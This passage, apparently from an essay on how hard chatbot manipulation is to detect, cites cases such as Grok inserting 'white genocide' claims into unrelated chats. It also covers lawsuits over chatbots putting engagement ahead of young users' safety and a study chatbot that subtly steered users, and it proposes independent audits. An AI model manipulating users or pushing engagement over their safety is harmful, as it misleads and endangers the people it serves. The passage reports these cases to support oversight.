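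A case from the following month was even easier to spot. Velez and colleagues describe how Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. They cite it to illustrate the fear that companies could change a chatbot's instructions or training to influence users, but it isn't evidence that a model had learned from its users which claims would persuade them. Outside correction can also be much slower. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users, amid concern that chatbots put continued engagement ahead of safety.

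All these cases became public because somebody noticed a problem, so we can't learn much from them about how common successful manipulation is. If a chatbot in a real product steered users as subtly as Salvi and colleagues' chatbot did, few users might complain. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly send a chatbot the same prompts and look for changes in its answers, which wouldn't depend on users noticing a problem.
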